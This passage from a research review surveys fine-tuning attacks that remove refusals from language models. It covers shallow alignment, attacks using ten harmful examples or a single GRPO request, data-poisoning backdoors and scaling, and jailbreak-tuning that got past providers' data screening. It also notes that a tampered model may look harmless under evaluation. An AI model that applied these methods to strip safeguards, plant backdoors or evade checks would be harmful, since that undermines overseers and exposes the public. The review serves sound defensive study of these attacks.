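| None (average over the tasks) | 7.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| 100 harmless examples of one kind | 74.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| 52,000 general instructions | 44.7% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
| 16,000 dialogue summaries | 39.0% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safer model in seven of these eight comparisons, and in all eight when the researchers repeated them with 1,000 safety examples. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. The 10.3-point gap after dialogue summaries, which the paper highlights, partly reflects a difference in starting safety, because the 13B models with similar data were on average 6.3 points less safe before any later fine-tuning. The 7B models started equally safe, and their gaps were at most 5 points. The results are also quite noisy.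 In one 7B comparison, 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples gave a model 8 points less safe than the most similar examples did, which the theory would not predict.

The amount of safety data mattered more. After training on dialogue summaries, the 7B model gave unsafe answers 56% of the time with no safety data and 30% with the full set. After training on the 100 harmful examples, those rates were 75% and 64%. More safety examples seem to help a well-meaning developer considerably but do little to stop an attacker.

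Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model taught to refuse using a narrow range of examples overfits to them, so similar new data easily overwrite what it learned. They recommend keeping safety data private, and suggest that a provider with several safety-trained models could give each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's own data. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* cautions that the result may depend on the similarity measure and may not carry over to companies' more complicated safety training.

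### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Supervised training, RLHF and DPO may all be fragile for the same reason. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that all three methods mainly change the first few tokens of an answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

A base model becomes much safer when researchers start its answers with a refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when each answer was made to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear to work well just by making such openings likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful test requests with "I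 cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then compared safety-trained models with their base models as both read the same harmful answers. At each position, they measured how differently the two predicted the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, where *p* is its probability in the safety-trained model and *q* its probability in the base model. D is zero when the two models' predictions match. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

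Safety training that only makes a model less likely to start complying with harmful requests leaves it exposed to fine-tuning attacks. Suppose a base model starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time and, once it has started, finishes the answer 90% of the time. It gives the full answer in 63% of cases. If safety training cuts the first figure to 1% and leaves the second alone, the model gives the full answer in 0.9% of cases. An attacker can then bring the rate back to 63% by restoring only the first figure.

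Ordinary safety training does little to change how likely a model is to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. The refusals people write as training examples don't begin with half a harmful answer. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it rarely penalizes what the model would have written after a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues also tracked a fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat as it ran. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where the training signal was also strongest. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

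Their proposed fix is to train on answers that start badly and recover. Each safety example has a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. The training minimises

α × average of −log *p*(*r* | *x*, *h*₁…*h*ₖ) + (1 − α) × average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*′)

The first term teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Half the time *k* is zero, and otherwise it is a random number up to 100. The second term uses harmless requests *x*′ with the model's original answers *y* to preserve its ordinary behaviour. With α at 0.2 and 256 safety examples, this further training changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's general ability very little. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 57.0% of the time and the retrained model 4.5%.

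The improvement helped little against fine-tuning attacks. The retrained model lost somewhat less safety than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. An attacker who can change the weights can train away refusals later in a response as well as those at the start. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, co-author Prateek Mittal calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

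Other studies suggest that ordinary methods differ in how far into an answer they work. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that DPO was worse than supervised training on safe answers at getting a model to refuse after a harmful opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that DPO works deeper into the answer when training follows a staged curriculum. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as much, on average, as standard DPO. Both studies tested resistance to harmful openings, and the results with recovery examples are a reason not to assume that such gains survive fine-tuning.

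"Shallow" also describes a model's output better than its activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of its answers and found that the activations there separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly the further the answer had gone. So a model's activations can strongly indicate that a text is harmful while the model continues to write it.

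The best support for the hypothesis comes from a second experiment by Qi and colleagues, in which they changed the later fine-tuning instead of the safety training. Their method limits how far the first five tokens can move from the original model's predictions. It multiplies the usual training signal at position *t* by

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(β*d*))

where *d* is how much the log-probability of the wanted token has risen since training began, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start *d* is 0 and *w* is 1, so training proceeds as usual. Once the token has become about 7.4 times as likely, *d* is 2. With β at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, *w* is then 0.04 and learning there has nearly stopped. With β at 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, *w* is still 0.90.

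After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT 81.6%. With the limit, the rates were 4.6% and 1.9%. Both models still learned harmless tasks about as well as before in most tests, though Llama's accuracy on school maths problems was 37.4% with the limit and 41.7% without it. These results are strong evidence that the attack works largely through the opening tokens. The limit could work as a defence only when the provider runs the fine-tuning itself, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

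## How few examples suffice, and what model size changes

A fine-tuning attack should need little data if it mainly has to change how a model begins its answers. Experiments since 2023 support this. Researchers have succeeded with about 100 harmful examples, then with ten, and then with a single request that had no example answer. Larger models seem slightly more vulnerable than smaller ones, but how much more depends on what a study measures.

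### From a hundred examples to ten

In 2023, researchers typically used about 100 harmful examples to remove refusals from open models of several families. Later tests by Gong and colleagues on three 7B models confirmed that this is more than enough for models of that generation. Qi and colleagues found that ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo but had much less effect on Llama-2-7b-Chat.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, fine-tuned two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 100, 50, 25 or 10 were harmful. For each mixture they tried five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. As few as ten harmful examples, 0.2% of the total, could remove almost all refusals. Training on the harmless text alone had only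 a limited effect.

Ten examples can suffice in a well-tuned attack, but an arbitrary ten may do much less. The models became more harmful with more harmful examples, more passes and higher learning rates, so an attacker with few examples can partly make up for this with more passes or a higher learning rate. Some forms of jailbreak-tuning beat plain harmful examples at intermediate combinations of these settings, but all attacks achieved little at the weakest combinations and did about equally well at the strongest.

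Extra data adds fairly little beyond a few dozen examples. Hossain and colleagues' best LoRA runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and about 0.7 with 3,000.

The number of examples needed hardly matters to someone attacking an open-weight model, who can collect thousands of harmful examples as easily as ten. It matters more to a provider that screens uploads and to a developer who cleans data before fine-tuning. Suppose a company wants to train a model on 5,000 old forum posts, 100 of which are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful posts would leave ten in the data. These would probably do less damage than the ten examples in the experiment, which were hand-picked for being harmful and detailed, but the company could not assume that so few would be harmless.

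### One request and no example answers

All these attacks need someone to supply harmful answers for the model to imitate. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needed no such answers. Microsoft (2026), the researchers' employer, describes GRPO as a common way to make models more helpful and better behaved, but the researchers used it to reward the opposite behaviour.

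The model first writes several answers to the same harmful request. A second language model grades each one, with higher marks for harmful, detailed answers that do what the user asked. The method then compares each grade with the rest of the group. If answer *i* has grade *r*ᵢ, and the group's grades have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose four answers get grades of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the advantages are −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the fourth answer more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original in other respects. In the next round the model's answers are a little more compliant on average, and the process repeats. The model is given no example of full compliance. It only has to produce some answers that refuse less than others, which may be why a mild request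 works. If a model refused in much the same way every time, the grades would barely differ and there would be little to reinforce.

This experiment used a fairly mild request for disinformation. The request counts as one example only in the sense that a person wrote one line. The model generated many answers and the grader judged each one, so the attack needs computing power and a capable grader instead of written examples. The attack is still easier to prepare than earlier ones because nobody has to find or write harmful answers.

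Russinovich and colleagues attacked 15 models this way, first with the single request and then with a larger set. The models include Google's Gemma, Mistral AI's Ministral 3 and three that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives StrongREJECT scores. Its last column gives the share of requests from another test, Sorry-Bench, that each model complied with after training on the single request.

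| Model | Before | One request | Many requests | Sorry-Bench, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 98% |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 88% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 88% |
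| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 97% |

Averaged over the 15 models, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.59 with one request and to 0.64 with many. The scores come from the small grading model that Hossain and colleagues used as their second judge, which rates answers lower than GPT-4o mini does. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.72 is close to the 0.76 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged on the same scale under TamperBench's malicious attacks, which used 1,350 examples.

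Using many requests instead of one seems to help the attacker mainly by doing less harm to the model's other abilities. With one request, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by more than two points in only one of the 15 models. The damage was greater on a test of following exact instructions, such as a required format or length. The DeepSeek Llama model's score on that test dropped from 58.6% to 25.0% with one request and to 54.5% with many. Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 72.5% to 52.5% with one and to 70.4% with many.

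The table leaves out the paper's results on three other safety tests because a model that no longer works can still have a high success rate on them. Russinovich and colleagues compared their attack with abliterated models that other people had published. One of these, a copy of Ministral 3 14B Instruct, was plainly broken. It scored 24.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and about 2% on school maths problems. It scored 0.01 on StrongREJECT and 0% on Sorry-Bench, but its success rate was between 85% and 90% on the three omitted tests, which all use the same classifier to detect harmful text.

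The ranking of the families depends on the attack. Qwen2.5 7B had the second-lowest score after training on one request but was among the highest after many, while Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score after one and was near the middle after many. An attacker can also use the published abliterated copies, which did better than GRPO on the Qwen models. If an attacker tries every method and keeps the best result, the highest StrongREJECT scores are 0.73 to 0.79 for the four Qwen models, 0.65 to 0.76 for the Ministral models, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.54 to 0.69 for the DeepSeek models, 0.61 and 0.64 for the two Gemma models, and 0.61 for gpt-oss-20B.

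This puts Gemma and gpt-oss a little ahead of the other large developers' models, but it is weak evidence that their refusals last longer. After the most effective attack on Sorry-Bench, the two Gemma models complied with at least 98% of requests and gpt-oss-20B with 93%. Most of the gap in StrongREJECT scores therefore probably comes from how specific and convincing the models' answers were. The paper reports one figure for each model and method, with no margin of error, and its experiments did not include a search for the strongest settings like the one Hossain and colleagues ran.

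#### Why one request affects so many others

Before the attack, gpt-oss-20B complied with 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, which range from medical advice to terrorism. After training on the disinformation request, it complied with 93% and refused less often in every category, so the effect of the training evidently extended beyond disinformation.

Russinovich and colleagues ran two experiments to find the cause. They first asked Gemma 3 12B, before and after the attack, to rate 100 requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. They take this as a sign that the attack changed the model's general sense of what is harmful. But the ratings might have fallen only because the attack trained the model to go along with users.

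The second experiment used a small set of directions inside Gemma 2 9B that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The original model refused all 42 test requests. Removing its own directions cut refusals to 28.6%, while removing the directions found in the attacked copy cut them only to 61.9%. The two sets differed by an average angle of 29 degrees. The attack had apparently shifted the directions that refusal depends on without erasing them, so a single change of this kind could weaken refusals on every subject.

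### The same small dose in larger models

These results don't show whether larger models need fewer examples, because most of the models are similar in size. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy, et al., 2024) studied the question directly with 24 models from 1.5B to 72B parameters. The eight model series were Google's Gemma (1 and 2), Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2) and 01.AI's Yi (1.5).

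The researchers trained each model on 5,000 examples with LoRA for five passes. In the test of refusals, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the examples were harmful and the rest were passages from books. After each pass, the researchers gave the model 50 StrongREJECT requests. Their main measure, the learned score, is the StrongREJECT score after training minus the score before, so it excludes any compliance the model showed before training.

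They then fitted a regression, which can be written as

learned score = *α*ₛ + *γ*ₚ + *β* log *N*

*N* is the number of parameters. The constant *α*ₛ differs between series, so the regression compares a large Llama 3 with a small Llama 3 rather than Llama models with Qwen models. The constant *γ*ₚ differs with the share of harmful examples. The slope *β* is the average change in learned score as models in the same series get larger, with the share of harmful examples held fixed.

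After five passes the slope was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. A slope this large would be very unlikely if model size made no difference (*p* = 0.001). The slope was 0.037 after the first pass and between 0.056 and 0.063 after each later one, so the result does not depend on when the researchers stopped training.

The slope's practical meaning depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not give. In statistics and most statistical software, "log" usually means the natural logarithm. With that base, a model ten times larger has a learned score 0.063 × 2.303 = 0.145 higher. With base 10, the difference is 0.063. The standard error gives a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.24 for the natural logarithm and 0.02 to 0.10 for base 10.

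Suppose an 8B model's score rises by 0.40 after training on a few dozen harmful examples. For an 80B model in the same series, the regression predicts a rise of about 0.55 if it uses the natural logarithm of model size, or 0.46 if it uses base 10. Either increase over the 8B model would be noticeable but would not separate safe models from unsafe ones.

Bowen and colleagues ran two further tests with the same design. In one, the harmful examples were politically biased commentary, and the slope was 0.040 (standard error 0.017). In the other, they taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the slope was 0.024 (standard error 0.016), too small to distinguish from zero. They found no consistent sign that the effect of size fades as the share of harmful examples drops, but the lowest share they tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples.

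The researchers suggest two explanations. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and this may apply equally to harmful examples. Alternatively, safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. Testing whether size speeds up the learning of harmless behaviour just as much could distinguish between the two, but the researchers leave this to later work.

Answer quality may also account for part of the slope. Once two models have both stopped refusing, the larger one will usually write the better answer and score higher. The training settings could matter too. Bowen and colleagues used the same settings at every size, and these may have suited larger models better.

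### Gemma 2 may run the other way

In Gemma 2, the larger models learned less from the harmful data than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this, and they singled out Gemma 2 after seeing that its slope against model size was the lowest of the eight series. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, so they used a Bayesian method that moves each slope towards the average, and moves less certain estimates further.

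With this correction, Gemma 2's slope in the refusal test was −0.063 after five passes, with a 96% probability that the true slope is below zero. In the political bias test it was −0.141, with a probability above 99.9%. A second correction, which does not use Bayesian assumptions, gave −0.122 for refusals, with a 95% range from −0.207 to −0.035. The insecure code test showed no clear trend.

Google released Gemma 2 in only three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, so a single unusual model could skew the trend across sizes. The researchers point out that the 2B version is more vulnerable than other models of about its size. The larger two may therefore be ordinary, in which case the series would not show how to make a large model resistant. The researchers also mention distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, as a possible cause, but they did not test it.

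Two other results fit the explanation that the 2B model is weak. It placed ninth of eleven in Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking, although that ranking mostly reflects knowledge of biology. The 9B model was also not very robust, since Russinovich and colleagues needed only a single request to raise its compliance on Sorry-Bench from 11% to 84%. None of these studies tested the 27B model against a strong attack. Until one does, the Gemma 2 results give good reason to doubt that size always makes a model more vulnerable, but they don't justify choosing a large Gemma model for its resistance.

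Gemma 2 also affects the overall result. When Bowen and colleagues left it out, the link between size and vulnerability became statistically significant in all three tests after every pass, apart from the first pass in the insecure-code test. Dropping the one exception after seeing the data would normally be a weak argument, but they do it to show what to expect if other developers' models do not share whatever makes Gemma 2 different.

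### Size when the attacker has plenty of data

Bowen and colleagues measured how much a small, fixed amount of harmful data changes a model's behavior, while TamperBench measures how much an attacker can change it with far more harmful data and 40 attempts. The table shows the second judge's average StrongREJECT score across the malicious attacks for each model size.

| Series | 0.6B | 1B | 1.7B | 3B | 4B | 8B |
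|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base | 0.65 | – | 0.72 | – | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 post-trained | 0.55 | – | 0.68 | – | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 base | – | 0.57 | – | 0.70 | – | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 post-trained | – | 0.74 | – | 0.78 | – | 0.76 |

In each series the largest model scored higher than the smallest, by 0.02 to 0.16. Above 3B or 4B, however, scores rise in two series and fall slightly in two others. Judged by these scores alone, models under 1B might seem to have the most durable safety training.

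Hossain and colleagues show that a small model can score lower after an attack without refusing much more often. Under the main judge, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. That difference in refusals explains only about a fifth of the gap in scores. The rest comes from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers, which make it less useful to a criminal but would give almost no protection to a company worried about abusive or embarrassing output.

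There are only three comparisons for larger models. Hossain and colleagues attacked Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct by LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, with 30 attempts each. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The next table compares these increases with what the slope of 0.063 would predict.

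| Comparison | Prediction, natural logarithm | Prediction, base 10 | TamperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The results fall between the two predictions, so they fit Bowen and colleagues' trend but don't show which logarithm they used. The match may be partly luck, because the predictions are for learned scores, the results are final scores, and StrongREJECT scores can be off by 0.05. The paper is also unclear about whether the 8B models were trained on the same 64 examples or on the 1,350 in the main comparison. If it was 1,350, the larger models became more harmful after training on about a twentieth as much data, and the effect of size is stronger than it appears in the table.

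The effect disappeared in the third comparison, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.89 under a form of jailbreak-tuning. A strong enough attack brings models of both sizes close to the maximum, leaving no room for a difference. Model size can still greatly affect how quickly an attack succeeds, even when it hardly changes the final score.

The GRPO results show the same contrast within one study. The 15 models include five pairs that differ mainly in size, each with one model of 7B or 8B parameters and one of 14B. The 14B model had the higher StrongREJECT score in all five pairs after training on a single request, by 0.09 on average, but in only one pair after training on many requests.

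With only five pairs, all five would point the same way one time in 16 even if size made no difference. Some of the gap also reflects damage to the smaller models. In four of the pairs, the smaller model's score for following exact instructions fell more than the larger one's after the single request. On Sorry-Bench, which judges whether a model complied but gives no extra credit for a better answer, the 14B model came out ahead in only three of the five pairs. Subtracting the starting scores, as Bowen and colleagues do, also reverses the order of the two Ministral reasoning models.

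### A constant number of documents

In a large 2025 study, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added harmful documents to their pretraining data. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, and about 250 documents were enough at every size. This result seems at first to contradict the idea that larger models are more vulnerable.

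The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on 6 billion, so the harmful documents made up a far smaller share of the largest model's data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. If the number of harmful documents needed stays constant, training on more text offers no protection.

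Both studies gave small and large models the same number of harmful items. The pretraining study found that these had about the same effect at each size, while Bowen and colleagues found that they had more effect on larger models. But the studies measured different things. The pretraining study tested whether a simple, low-stakes backdoor took hold in a model trained from scratch. Bowen and colleagues' main test measured how much safety training a few harmful examples undid in a finished model, using a scale on which better answers also score higher.

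The two studies are most alike in Bowen and colleagues' test with insecure code, which also plants a backdoor. The effect of size in that test was too small to distinguish from zero, so the studies hardly conflict on backdoors. An older experiment by Wan and colleagues, which Bowen and colleagues summarise, also suggests that the effect of size depends on the behaviour. When Wan and colleagues used harmful training examples to make models mistake negative reviews for positive ones, a 770M model made the mistake 40% of the time, and 3B and 11B models nearly always made it. When they tried to make the same models give useless answers, the 11B model was the least affected.

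The figure of 250 documents does not apply to refusals, because safety training comes after pretraining and removing it takes far fewer examples, as the attacks with ten show. It is also unclear whether the figure stays constant above 13B parameters or for more complicated behaviour. Still, for a developer deciding how carefully to clean a dataset, both studies suggest that the number of harmful items left in the data is a better guide to the risk than their percentage, and that a larger model is no reason to tolerate more of them.

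## Closed models offered for fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers can intervene before training, after training and whenever someone uses the result, but nobody can stop an attack on weights that the attacker has already downloaded. In 2025, researchers still removed most refusals from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models through such services. Their results give little reason to think that closed weights resist better than open ones. Any protection closed models have comes mainly from the provider's controls.

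### What a provider controls

A provider can reject the training data. Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically checks the uploaded examples for hate, violence, self-harm and other harmful content. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails, and Azure tells the customer which categories it found and doesn't charge for the job.

A provider can also test the model after training. Azure checks each tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can use it, and OpenAI tests all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. These tests can catch a model that no longer refuses harmful requests after training on harmless data, which a check of the data would miss. But they catch only behaviour that the test prompts trigger, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dangerous model may appear completely harmless under evaluation.

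Other controls apply while people use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and send nothing if the answer fails them. It can block individual users of a customer's product, and a customer that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access. A provider can also retire the underlying model, which disables every tuned version of it.

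All these controls can protect the public even if the weights offer no resistance. Suppose fine-tuning makes a closed model comply with 90% of harmful requests, and a filter stops 95% of the harmful answers. Users then get harmful answers to 4.5% of those requests. A second model with no filter that complies with 30% would give users harmful answers far more often, even though its weights resisted better. An outside tester sees only the combined effect of the weights and the filter. If the first provider removed its filter, or a thief copied the weights, the rate would rise to 90%.

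### What the attacks achieved

Murphy and colleagues' study of jailbreak-tuning was mainly about closed models, though it included some experiments on Llama and Qwen. The researchers ran all their attacks on seven closed models but, because of the cost, only some on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main attacks used 100 harmful examples. The researchers then tested each model on 60 StrongREJECT requests, and GPT-4o mini graded the responses.

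A smaller study, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), also attacked Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and an open-weight 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The table combines the two studies.

| Model | Fine-tuning service | Did the service screen training data? | StrongREJECT score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
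| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8 or more |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8 or more |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8 or more |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Yes | 0.8 or more |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | Yes | 0.8 or more |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | No | 0.8 or more |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google Vertex AI | No | 0.8 or more |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google Vertex AI | No | Over 0.8 (February study) |
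| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Yes | Up to 0.55 at the smallest dose of harmful examples |

Screening did not stop these attacks. The scores for the first seven models come from the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning, and Murphy and colleagues found that it scored close to the maximum on every model. They plot the scores without listing exact values, but the differences at the top are too small to rank the providers. With 60 requests, the score from a single attack could be off by about 0.1.

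The strongest attacks used jailbreaks that press a model to put helpfulness ahead of caution. These jailbreaks had limited effect when used only as prompts. In an earlier test by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests that came with one of them, but only 4% after fine-tuning on examples containing the same jailbreak. Murphy and colleagues also tried several other strong jailbreak prompts on models they had not fine-tuned. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 and the other models below 0.5. However, the researchers ran each prompt only once, and some of these methods rely on repeated attempts.

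Weaker attacks gave more varied results. GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples, but 0.7 or more when the researchers added a harmless instruction about style to the same kind of examples. For GPT-4, the researchers compared the most kinds of attack with harmful examples making up 0.5% of the training data, the smallest proportion they tested. Plain examples left it refusing between 88% and 95% of requests, with scores of 0.03 to 0.06. A known jailbreak raised its scores to between 0.36 and 0.45, and a neutral-sounding instruction raised them to between 0.46 and 0.55. At 2%, the proportion used in the main tests, the same jailbreak still scored 0.24 to 0.51 higher than plain examples.

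So the added wording does not have to be a jailbreak, and the researchers do not know why it matters so much. In February they suggested that it focuses the training on one weak point instead of spreading it over every way of phrasing a request. This explanation fits the jailbreaks better than it fits the bland instruction. On Llama and Qwen, the harmless additions did not help consistently.

Scores differed widely between models after training on plain harmful examples but were much closer together after jailbreak-tuning. TamperBench showed the same pattern in open models, where most of the differences between families disappeared under stronger attacks. A closed model may therefore seem to resist training on plain harmful examples only because that attack is weak.

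### What the models could still do

Murphy and colleagues tested general ability only in the four newer OpenAI models, using 570 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini lost ability after every kind of fine-tuning. The other three scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before it. In all four, jailbreak-tuning preserved ability at least as well as plain harmful training.

A sample of 570 questions can miss a drop of two or three points, but it would show a collapse like the one that made the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B nearly useless. The only evidence about the capability of Gemini and Claude is indirect, and comes from the specific and convincing answers that a high StrongREJECT score requires. Neither test measures whether an attacked model's harmful instructions would work.

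In the February study, one version of the DeepSeek model scored above 0.93 and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers had become much worse. They chose a lower-scoring version as their main result because it still gave detailed answers.

They also looked for subjects on which the DeepSeek model consistently refused requests and found none. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the model answered even the request it refused most often seven times. The other models behaved similarly.

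### Whether newer models are more vulnerable

Murphy and colleagues report that more recent models appeared more vulnerable in several cases. The clearest evidence comes from Google's two Flash models. Because Vertex AI did not screen the data, the researchers could compare fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data with fine-tuning on an entirely harmful dataset. The newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was already near the maximum score after the small amount, so the entirely harmful dataset raised its score by only 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with around 50 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

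This suggests that it takes a smaller amount of harmful data to remove Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals than the older model's. It doesn't show that a determined attacker can make Gemini 2.0 Flash more harmful in the end, since the older model largely catches up with enough data. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the easiest to jailbreak with prompts alone, so its safeguards may have been weaker before fine-tuning rather than easier to remove.

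OpenAI's models provide weaker support. When Bowen and colleagues trained them on politically biased commentary, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached near-maximum bias scores and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. But a more capable model may learn more from any examples, as Bowen and colleagues suggested for the larger open models. The GPT-4 scores of 0.55 and below come from a smaller dose of harmful examples, so they can't be fairly compared with GPT-4o's.

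Two generations of one Google model and a few OpenAI models are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that more time to work on safety will make a provider's next model more resistant. At full strength, the attacks bring old and new models to nearly the same score, and the newer model is then more dangerous because it can do more.

### When OpenAI's tests caught the damage

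OpenAI's controls stopped some attacks. OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, with no special safeguards. That November, it let selected customers fine-tune GPT-4 and checked their training data. When it added GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in mid-2024, it also began testing the tuned models. Bowen and colleagues inferred this history partly from their own results, since OpenAI does not publish full details.

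They submitted 15 training sets for each of the two newer models. The table shows how many runs OpenAI blocked. All but one of the blocks came after training had finished.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini, runs blocked | GPT-4o, runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages only | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Book passages and harmful answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Book passages and politically biased commentary | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
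| Computer code, with or without planted weaknesses | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All eight runs with harmful answers failed OpenAI's tests, and the researchers never got to use the models. This is the best evidence in these studies that testing a tuned model can work. The models presumably failed because training had made them harmful. If so, the service blocked access to models whose weights had not resisted the attack, so the service's protection and the weights need to be assessed separately.

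OpenAI also blocked three of the four runs on ordinary book passages, so its tests were less discriminating than their eight successes suggest. Some of those models may have become less safe, since harmless training can weaken refusals. But that would not explain why GPT-4o failed after training on book passages alone and passed after training on book passages with biased commentary, even though the second run left it with a near-maximum bias score. Bowen and colleagues could not explain the difference either. A version of GPT-4o mini also passed the tests after learning, to a moderate degree, to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

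A strict test can block an honest customer's model after harmless training, in which case the customer loses time and may not learn what to change. A provider that loosens the test to avoid this will let more harmful models through. Murphy and colleagues suggest that providers set the sensitivity of their checks by how easily each model loses its refusals, which would mean stricter checks for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

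### What providers changed

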